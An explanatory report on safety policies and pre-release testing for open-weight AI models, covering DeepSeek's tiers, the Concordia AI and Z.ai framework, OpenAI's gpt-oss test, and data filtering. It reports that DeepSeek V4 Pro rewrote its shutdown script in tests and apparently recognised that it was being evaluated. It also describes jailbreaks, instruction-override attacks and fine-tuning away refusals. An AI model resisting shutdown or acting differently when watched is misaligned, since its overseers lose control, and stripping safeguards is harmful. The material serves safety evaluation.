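| Tier | The model's level in the domain | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
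|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, protective measures, a test without server-side safeguards, consideration of staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | A red-line analysis showing a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

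A red-line analysis assesses how close the release would come to an outcome DeepSeek considers unacceptable. Guancha reports that DeepSeek takes its red lines from Framework 2.0, which has five kinds of red line for the four domains. The analysis considers residual risk, the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards that will still work. At L2, DeepSeek prioritizes protections that last after release.

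The fullest account of the policy, by Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, also describes how DeepSeek records its risk estimates. For each harm it writes down:

- how severe the harm would be;
- how likely it is;
- how uncertain the estimate is, and why;
- how much risk this release adds to what already exists;
- how much it adds to the total that has built up over successive releases.

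DeepSeek will not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists pausing the release, switching to another version and removing the dangerous capability as possible responses.

An AI science and technology ethics committee oversees DeepSeek's risk management. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. They come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also promises to keep the teams that evaluate safety independent of those that manage releases.

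### An invented model in the three tiers

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a model called Heron. The model and the scores below, which are out of 100, are invented, and the real policy sets no such numbers.

| Domain | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier models | Heron | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 50 | 75 | 45 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 70 | 52 | L1 |
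| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 62 | L3 |

Heron is well behind the frontier on average, but its result for loss of control puts it in L3 for that risk. DeepSeek could still offer Heron through its own service if the filters and monitoring kept the risk acceptable, but it could publish the weights only if its analysis showed a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

Suppose the analysis shows no such margin. DeepSeek retrains the model, and the new version scores 50 for loss of control, which puts it in L2. Heron is now in L2 for two domains and L1 for the other two. DeepSeek must carry out the red-line analysis, apply its protective measures, test the bare model, and consider releasing it in steps. If the ethics committee then approves, anyone can download Heron.

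If DeepSeek instead waits six months, and another company publishes a model that scores 72 for cyberattacks and 55 for loss of control, the retrained Heron falls into L1 everywhere and needs only the usual assessment, even though it has not changed. The policy judges a release by its marginal risk, and Heron now gives attackers little that they cannot already download. But Heron's abilities are no less harmful than before. If the rival's model was too dangerous to publish, the tiers would still let DeepSeek publish Heron without a red-line analysis. Recording the accumulated risk could expose this problem, although the accounts of the policy give no total at which DeepSeek would stop.

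The upper boundary also moves. The leading open-weight models have trailed closed ones by several months, so few of DeepSeek's models are likely to reach L3 unless they are unusually strong in a single domain. A model would need far more cyber skill to reach L3 if DeepSeek counts closed models available only to vetted users, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, than if it counts only those on general sale.

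### What DeepSeek leaves to judgement

ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and does not commit to publishing its full analyses of safety margins. Relying on judgement is defensible, since there is no agreed unit for biological or manipulation risk, and a precise limit could give a false impression of accuracy. The closed developers' thresholds also require a good deal of judgement. The lack of a commitment to publish the full analyses makes the L3 rule hard to check, because an outsider may learn that DeepSeek found a sufficient margin without learning how large it was or how DeepSeek estimated it.

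DeepSeek does promise to publish a model card with every new general-purpose model. The card is to confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy and name the domains covered. It is also to summarise the test results, including those of outside evaluators, and give the reasons for the release. Outsiders could then at least check whether DeepSeek's reasons fit its results.

DeepSeek's promise about licences is weaker. Cheng reports that the company's licence agreements and acceptable-use terms are meant to cover the harms in the policy. But DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Separate terms could forbid misuse, though DeepSeek could not detect most violations.

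DeepSeek's committee has the power to refuse publication, which is more than many safety policies offer. But its members include people from the product and operations teams, who may have reasons to want the release. Liu doubts more generally whether companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with business.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate a version of its V4 Pro model, and the evaluation appeared about a week before the policy. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. This arrangement protects the findings from the client's influence better than one that lets the client edit the report. But Concordia AI also co-wrote the red lines that DeepSeek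 uses, so a second evaluator would be more likely to notice if those lines were in the wrong place.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

DeepSeek's policy specifies when its own staff should stop a release. The framework that Concordia AI published with Z.ai in November 2026 instead makes recommendations for any developer of open-weight models near the frontier. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, say that it offers no definitive answers. Z.ai's involvement is good evidence of what the company considers sound practice, but weaker evidence of what it has committed to do.

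The framework takes its red lines and "yellow lines" from Framework 2.0. Yellow lines are early warnings that call for stronger precautions. The framework uses four dimensions to assess whether an open release would cross a line.

The first is the deployment environment, meaning where people run the model and under what controls. People may run a downloaded model in a hospital, a hobby project or a criminal operation, each with different controls or none.

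The second dimension is the threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the developer's own. They expect the groups to affect one another. For example, a professional team may do the difficult work of removing a model's safeguards and then share the altered copy for ordinary users to download.

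Enabling capability is what a model can do that makes a harmful outcome possible. Developers of closed models can measure this with the service's protections in place. Developers of open-weight models should estimate the most enabling capability a well-resourced group could get by training the weights further.

The last dimension is societal resilience, or how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. For example, DNA suppliers that check their orders make a biological attack harder, and good defensive software limits the damage from cyberattacks. Open release can increase resilience by giving defenders a model to run and adapt. A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together create more risk than society can absorb. This is an overall judgement, with no separate test for each dimension.

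Tse and colleagues conclude from this that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people want to misuse a model. If it is hosted, filters and account checks stop 900 of them, leaving 100 who can try. If its weights are downloadable, all 1,000 can try. A developer that accepts at most one expected success in either case could host the model if 1 in 100 attempts would succeed, but could release its weights only if no more than 1 in 1,000 would.

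The size of that gap depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. If the filters stopped only half of the attempts, the closed model could be only twice as good at the harmful task as the open one. Tse and colleagues concede that the contrast is less clear in practice, since customers can sometimes remove a hosted model's safeguards using fine-tuning that its developer sells. They also note that the largest open-weight models require expensive hardware and expertise, which excludes some would-be attackers. They allow for raising the thresholds over time if the wider community becomes good at finding and countering threats.

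Tying the threshold to societal resilience raises another difficulty, because the same model can be above the threshold for one society and below it for another. A developer cannot publish weights only for the countries that are ready for them, so a cautious developer would have to judge the release by the places least able to cope. Tse and colleagues do not settle whose resilience should count.

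The assessment places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if other people alter the model to be harmful, and the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and some follow-up. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict the release or widen access in stages, for example by admitting vetted researchers first or hosting the model while it considers publication, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a model is found to be in the red zone after its weights are public, hosting sites, defenders and others have to provide any remedy.

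The framework differs most from closed-model frameworks in its yellow zone. An open-weight developer cannot use filters and account checks to address an intermediate risk, so it has to change who gets the model or when they get it.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that openness makes worse, because they find no substantial evidence that it does. DeepSeek tests for loss of control before every open release. These positions are compatible, because a developer may need to know whether its model would resist being shut down even if publishing the weights doesn't make that more likely.

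### The policies side by side

The rows for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta describe the 2025 versions of their policies.

| Policy | Thresholds | Outside review | Who can stop a release | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Described capabilities, each tied to a safety level | Experts comment on some assessments | Chief executive and a responsible scaling officer | Safeguards assume the weights stay secret |
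| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" capability | Outside evaluators when OpenAI sees a need | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Same thresholds, tested on a harmfully trained copy |
| Google | Critical capability levels | Outside evaluators where relevant | A corporate governance body | Safeguards assume the weights stay secure |
| Meta | "Moderate", "high" and "critical" risk | Outside experts help identify threats | Senior managers | Same scale for open and closed release |
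| DeepSeek | Comparison with other models, then red lines | Results go in the model card; committee may invite experts | Ethics committee, for weights at L2 and L3 | Separate assessment and approval |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai | Yellow and red lines, judged on four dimensions | Audit for models beyond the closed frontier | Left to each developer | Lower capability threshold |

All five company policies leave the final decision to the company, so open and closed developers differ little on this point. Closed developers can also stop earlier, before or during training. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused the training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed a training run from November to January, according to both Guancha and Liu. DeepSeek also promises to assess its models during training, but the strictest rules in its policy apply to publication.

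DeepSeek's tiers depend unusually heavily on what other companies have released, but the idea is not limited to open-weight developers. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirms that the risks have changed and publicly announces the adjustment. Both rules reflect the fact that one company's caution achieves less once another has released something similar, but they also allow the least careful developer to lower the standard for the rest.

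The clearest difference is in how the policies treat model weights. Anthropic and Google try to keep theirs from leaking, while DeepSeek and the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework set conditions for releasing them. Meta's 2025 policy shows that not all open-weight developers adopted a separate, stricter standard.

DeepSeek and Z.ai did not reach their positions independently, either. According to Cheng's account of the text, DeepSeek defends open weights with the same list of benefits as the executive summary of the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, in the same order and nearly the same words. Both documents also take their red lines from Framework 2.0. Concordia AI was involved throughout, so the two companies may agree as much because they shared an adviser as because they both publish weights.

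## How models are tested before release

A threshold in a safety policy is useful only if the developer can tell whether its model has reached it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three main ways to test for dangerous misuse. Automated assessments score a model on a fixed set of questions or tasks. In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful help from the model. In uplift trials, people attempt a task with or without the model, and researchers compare the results to see how much the model helped.

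Open-weight and closed developers can both use these methods, but they need to test different things. A closed developer can test the system its customers will use, including its filters, while an open-weight developer should estimate the most that anyone could get from the weights, as Tse and colleagues recommend. Testing an open-weight model as released gives only a lower limit on its dangerous abilities, because a model that refuses every dangerous question may answer them all once someone trains it not to refuse. Tse and colleagues add that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards widens as models get larger.

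Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. An open-weight developer has to resolve or accept such doubts before publishing a model's weights.

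### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of gpt-oss-120b before it published the model's weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier developers, such as Google with Gemma and Meta with Llama 3, had estimated possible harms by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. To find out what a determined attacker could turn the model into, the OpenAI team trained it towards harmful tasks.

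The imagined attacker had technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. This did not reduce the model's general abilities. The team then trained versions to perform as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, using relevant practice tasks and tools such as a web browser. It left out self-improvement, the other risk that OpenAI tracks, because it judged that the model was far from dangerous in that area and that a little more training was unlikely to change this.

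The team compared the altered model with three models that attackers could already download, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The team also tested OpenAI's closed model o3, to represent what attackers might get from a hosted service. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold. In the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent the model after someone had bypassed its safeguards.

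In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four benchmarks and below it on the others. The altered model answered written questions very well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though on most of the benchmarks an existing open-weight model scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 on these tests and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

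The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. Removing refusals didn't help because the original model had never refused the cyber tasks. Most failures came from poor handling of long tasks, such as mismanaging time or stopping too soon. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that solving three-quarters of the professional-level hacking challenges would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching code offline might manage that many, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

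Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open-weight models but does not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The test could have overstated or understated the risk. OpenAI gave its own model extra training and tools but did not do the same for the rival open-weight models, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what those models could already do. It also used small training sets and simple tools, so a better-prepared attacker might get more from the weights than OpenAI did.

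### What the outside reviewers could judge

METR (2025) and other outside reviewers examined the method before the release. OpenAI gave them a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and records from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent, and later judged that OpenAI had implemented five of those and partly addressed the other.

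OpenAI did not fully meet METR's request for clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches the "High" threshold. It replied that it considers all the evidence together, and later said that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. This weakens the comparison with o3, which was close to "High". o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations, so its position below the threshold seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. Scoring below o3 is reassuring only if o3 was safely below the threshold, and outsiders could not check where the threshold was.

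The review was also narrow. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether it should publish the weights, so the review is better evidence for OpenAI's testing method than for its decision to publish. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. The test did not cover, for example, a biology company that retrained the model for legitimate purposes and then published the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It removed one reference to confidential drafts at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

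Zhang argues that developers too often leave their assumptions about attackers vague and should state them before testing. Zhang proposes a profile of the attacker that covers technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Readers could then see which kind of attacker a finding such as "the model gives little help" applies to.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

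OpenAI's comparison with other models was an attempt to measure marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define this as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies, such as web search. To assess it, an analyst:

1. identifies the threat and the likely attackers;
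2. describes the risk that exists without open models;
3. describes the existing defences;
4. looks for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. considers how easily people could defend against the addition;
6. states the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

The marginal risk of open models depends on the harm. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent. People could already make such images with photo-editing software, but open models can be tuned to depict a specific person and are easy for non-experts to use. The researchers found low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, but that finding dates from early 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

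The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right way to judge the dangers of openness. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI relied on "a moving target" when it used this approach for gpt-oss. As existing models improve, a developer can publish a more dangerous model and still find that it adds little risk beyond theirs. They also object that the standard was part of OpenAI's internal framework and that no outside body oversaw the decision.

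An example with invented numbers shows how the increases add up. Suppose experts put the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack at 1% a year and consider anything above 2% unacceptable. Six developers each release an open-weight model that raises the chance by 0.2 percentage points, and each developer's rule allows an increase of up to 0.25 points. After five releases the chance is 2%, and the sixth takes it to 2.2%. Every developer kept to its rule, but together they more than doubled the risk and exceeded the 2% limit. The problem is even harder to notice in relative terms, because the first release increases the existing risk by a fifth and the sixth by only a tenth.

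Wallace and colleagues anticipate this objection, writing that open-weight developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, so that a series of small steps does not add up to a dangerous level. OpenAI's "High" threshold was meant to be such an absolute limit, since it does not rise just because a rival publishes a stronger model. But outsiders cannot confirm that a threshold is unchanged if they don't know what it is. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the accumulated change calls for a different threshold, and DeepSeek's policy includes a record of accumulated risk.

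An absolute limit works well only if most developers who could cross it agree to observe it. The sixth developer in the example could truthfully reply that keeping its model private would leave the risk at 2%, not return it to 1%. If a competitor were about to publish a similar model anyway, holding back would only delay the increase. Better defences can also reduce the total risk. If they halved the risk remaining after the sixth release, it would fall to 1.1% with all the models still available.

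OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, and so also assumed that an attacker could get past o3's safeguards. If those safeguards would stop most attackers, publishing gpt-oss added more risk than the comparison implies. Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that closed models are safe without examining their safeguards.

### Testing without guardrails

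In a guardrail-free evaluation, testers switch off every protection that runs on the server but do not train the model to behave worse. DeepSeek commissioned an assessment from Concordia AI, which tested a version of V4 Pro with and without these guardrails. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations in the 84-page report: 16 of capabilities, 13 of behaviour and seven of resistance to attack.

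One of the behaviours was resistance to being turned off. The model rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

The 12% figure is the better guide for companies that use the model through a similarly protected service, and the 40% figure is better for those that run the weights on their own machines without adding protections, even if they do nothing to make the model misbehave. A worst-case fine-tuning test estimates what attackers could do with a model, while a guardrail-free evaluation also covers accidents that could happen to honest users.

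The exact percentages may not reflect real use, because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, including on the benchmark for resisting shutdown. This might have made it behave better than it would in real use, or it might have treated the situation as a game and behaved worse. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese AI-safety group had also found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down.

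Concordia AI also tested the model with jailbreaks that adapted to its defences. These lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Someone planning to download the weights would therefore learn very little from a report that gave only the scores with guardrails.

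However, Concordia AI tested the model through an API, without examining or altering its weights, so this was not a worst-case test. It found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models, but an attacker might increase them with further training.

Testing without guardrails is useful for closed models too. *ChannelGuard* (2026), a study of attacks on systems made up of several AI agents, found that whether a provider filtered the model explained the results better than whether the model was open. GPT-5 ran behind a filter on Microsoft's Azure service. Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku, also closed models, had no such filter and often behaved more like Meta's downloadable Llama than like GPT-5. Attacks in which a user's message tries to override the system's instructions succeeded about a third of the time against the filtered GPT-5 and about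 four-fifths of the time against a model without a filter. Because the models differed as well as the filtering, this is weaker evidence about filters than Concordia AI's test of one model in two settings. *ChannelGuard* recommends testing both open and closed models in at least one setting without a provider's filter when possible.

The guardrails on an open-weight model can differ between hosting companies, and other parts of the service may too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same tasks through two hosts. The model missed the information it was supposed to find 61% of the time on Baidu's service and 42% of the time on Novita's. With only about 50 runs on each, chance may explain part of the difference. Still, the difference is a good reason for a business to test the hosted version it plans to use rather than rely on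 the developer's results.

### Proportional evaluation

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that most current tests were designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation", which takes those risks into account. Of the 37 open-weight model families they reviewed, all released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one met all of criteria PE1 to PE4, and most met none. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, use "proportionality" differently, to refer to whether the information from a test justifies the burden of running it.

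The main argument for testing open-weight models differently is that mistakes can have more serious consequences, since the developer cannot recall the weights. People who download the model can also alter it in ways the original tests did not cover, so it makes sense for the developer to test altered versions before release. Closed developers that let customers fine-tune their models face a smaller version of the same problem, and should test what customers could do through fine-tuning.

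The main objections to fine-tuning tests are cost and difficulty. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that these tests need a lot of computing power, so they are hard to repeat across the thousands of models now available. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes tests with malicious fine-tuning as necessary for judging the worst case but still uncommon. It adds that researchers do not yet know how to estimate that worst case rigorously. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way, it used its most effective training methods, which few universities or startups could match.

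Tse and colleagues answer part of this objection by matching the amount of testing to a model's capability. They reserve the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit, for open-weight models that surpass the most capable closed models. Models at the same level as those closed models need standardised tests, and models well below it need only a simplified evaluation. A university publishing a small model would have little extra work.

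This makes it important to measure how far a model lags behind the frontier, but the estimate depends on the test. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on AISI's short cyber tasks, but in simulated network attacks it matched only a model almost seven months older. For general capability, CAISI estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. A developer could use the test with the longest lag to justify skipping other tests it ought to run. Judging each type of risk separately, as DeepSeek does with its tiers, would make this harder.

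Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any important change to a model's training data, design, available tools or method of release. A developer that had hosted a model for some months would therefore have to repeat those tests before publishing the weights, because users could then do more with the model even if it had not changed.

### Who can test, when and with what access

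Publishing the weights also changes what outside testers can do.

| Tester and stage | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Weights and internal records, with safeguards on or off | The same, but it also needs to test what others could make of the weights |
| Invited outsiders, before release | Whatever the developer allows | Whatever the developer allows |
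| Other outsiders, after release | The hosted service, usually with its safeguards on | The weights, without the developer's permission |
| Possible response after release | Repair, restrict or withdraw the model | Release a corrected version and warn users |

Safeguards can hinder outside testing of closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a comparison of GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 by the non-profit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark. The refusals are good evidence that Claude's safeguards worked against these requests, but they do not show what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. To find out, outsiders would need to bypass the safeguards themselves or use a version of the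 model without them, which only Anthropic could provide.

Outsiders can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. They can also keep an exact copy, so other researchers can repeat the test on the same model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists fixed versions and reproducible attacks among the advantages of evaluating open-weight models, and recommends that comparisons with closed models account for how much less outsiders can see of the closed ones. Otherwise, an open-weight model can look worse only because testers could examine it more thoroughly. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so permission to test them is of little use to a small research group that cannot run them.

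Outsiders get their best access to an open-weight model only after its developer has published the weights, when their findings can no longer prevent the release. Concordia AI published its assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro more than three months after the model's launch. The results can still help businesses that use the model and inform DeepSeek's decisions about the next one.

A developer can avoid the delay by giving outside testers access earlier. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test its Hy4 model before release. Early access can be partial. For gpt-oss, METR based its recommendations on documents, transcripts and discussions with OpenAI's researchers. Tse and colleagues recommend that auditors of open-weight models get the weights and the model's internal states, because an attacker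 will have both as soon as the developer publishes the model.

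## Which safeguards travel with the weights and which stay on the server

A downloaded model includes only the safeguards that its developer trained into it. Refusals and gaps in knowledge are part of the weights, so every copy starts with them. Filters, identity checks and account bans run on the developer's service, so a private copy works without them. A developer can publish other safeguards alongside the model but cannot make anyone use them.

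In the table, "fully" means that every copy has the safeguard and users cannot switch it off or undo it with a little extra training. "Partly" means that users can remove it, ignore it or go without it.

| Safeguard | What it does | Does it transfer? | Main weakness in a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Keeps hazardous material out of training | Fully | Users can supply the missing information |
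| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Partly | Further training can remove it |
| Tamper-resistant training | Makes the model harder to retrain for harm | Partly | Enough further training overcomes it |
| Companion safety classifier | Checks requests and answers with a second, published model | Partly | Users decide whether to run it |
| Licence | Forbids some uses | Partly | The developer can seldom detect violations |
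| Patches | Correct weaknesses found after release | Partly | Old copies stay in circulation |
| Input and output filters | Block harmful requests and answers on the service | Not at all | Requests do not pass through the service |
| Identity checks | Limit who can use the service | Not at all | Anyone can pass on a copy |
| Usage monitoring | Looks for signs of misuse | Not at all | The developer cannot see private use |
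| Account bans | Shut out people who misuse the model | Not at all | There is no account to close |

Any developer can filter training data and train a model to refuse harmful requests. These two practices therefore allow a fairer comparison of norms than the last four, which no developer can apply to copies of a model that other people run privately.

### What a filter on the server adds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model complies with 20% of harmful requests and a filter on the developer's server stops 95% of the resulting answers. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the model complies with 200 and the filter lets 10 answers through, so the hosted model's rate is 1%. If the developer publishes the weights, someone who runs them without the filter gets all 200 answers, 20 times as many, although the model itself has not changed.

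Repeating a request widens the gap in absolute terms. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, someone who makes a request five times gets at least one harmful answer 67% of the time without the filter and 5% of the time with it. The developer of a closed model might also notice the repeated attempts and close the account. In practice, when DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, AISI got past the refusal by trying again a few times.

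The calculation may overstate how well the filter works, because a skilled attacker could learn which wording it misses. It may also overstate how well the open-weight model's refusals work, because it assumes that the downloaded copy still refuses 80% of requests. If someone removed the refusals completely, the model alone would comply with all 1,000 requests, while a filter that still caught 95% would let through 50.

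Capability comparisons usually leave out this difference. TechInformed reports that when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, they switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. That was the right way to compare what the models can do, but it does not measure how much help an ordinary customer could get from each.

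### Refusal training

To train refusals, a developer shows the model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. This changes how the model responds but usually doesn't remove the underlying knowledge. Further training can therefore bring the harmful answers back, and AISI says anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

Many users don't need to do this training themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of published open-weight text models that people have tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

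Refusals can also weaken by accident. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may end up with a model that answers requests it used to decline. Customers of closed services can have the same problem if the developer sells fine-tuning, but the developer can still check the altered model and filter its answers.

Refusals are still worth having in an open-weight model. They stop people who ask for something harmful on impulse and lack the skill or patience to look further, and they give businesses a safer starting point. They also cost the developer little compared with training the model. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse and still published the weights, so open release cannot explain why the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks.

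### Filtering the training data

Data filtering aims to remove hazardous material before the model can learn from it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this safeguard survives open release. The team came from the UK's AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models. They wanted a model that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons but was otherwise normal.

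The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on the full data and the others on filtered versions. It trained each model on 550 billion tokens, so filtering did not reduce the amount of training.

The filter had up to two steps:

1. Software searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". A language model had drawn up the list from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in.
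2. A classifier, a small model trained to sort text into categories, read the remaining documents and removed those it judged hazardous.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the list caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5% of the documents there. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

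The team tested the models with questions on topics such as virology and the history of bioweapons. The answers are harmless but overlap with what a weapon-maker would need to know. When the models judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss in general knowledge outside biology, reading comprehension or common sense. However, O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

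The team then trained the models further on hazardous biology to see how quickly the knowledge would return. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the best earlier methods. Circuit breaking scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own use is therefore less likely to weaken the protection by mistake.

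Three hundred million tokens is a small amount, less than a thousandth of the tokens used in the models' original training, and the run took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can do some fine-tuning can probably do more of it. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power, since the biology documents they used come from a research collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble. It is unknown how much this would slow a capable attacker.

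### When the prompt supplies the information

A model cannot recall material that was filtered out of its training data, but it can still use that material when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. With the summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself, so filtering offers less protection as more people use models as agents.

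This failure matters most when the model does something useful with the passage that the user could not do. If the passage states the answer plainly, anyone who found it could read it. A more capable model might combine several sources or correct a faulty plan, but a test with the answer in the text does not measure either ability.

Circuit breaking made the models worse at using hazardous passages, so it complemented filtering. But no combination of defences withstood both further training and being given a passage containing the answer. The team also tried teaching models false information about the hazardous topics but found no convincing evidence that this improved on filtering alone.

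A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt, and a closed developer can make use of this. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model and storing it in a separate database that only trusted users can search. A vaccine researcher could then get full answers while the public could not. With open weights, the developer can't control what people put in the prompt, so filtering is more useful on a server even though it transfers fully with the weights.

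### Where filtering works

Filtering appears to work better against some harms than others. It worked for specialised biology because the knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Removing toxic text does not reliably stop a model from being toxic, and can leave it more vulnerable to some jailbreaks. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a tendency such as rudeness doesn't require precise knowledge.

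The method of filtering also matters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites OpenAI's finding that a version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. It also notes that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded many harmless documents, and that nobody knows whether larger models need stricter filtering because they learn more from each example. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter was poor, and have to start again.

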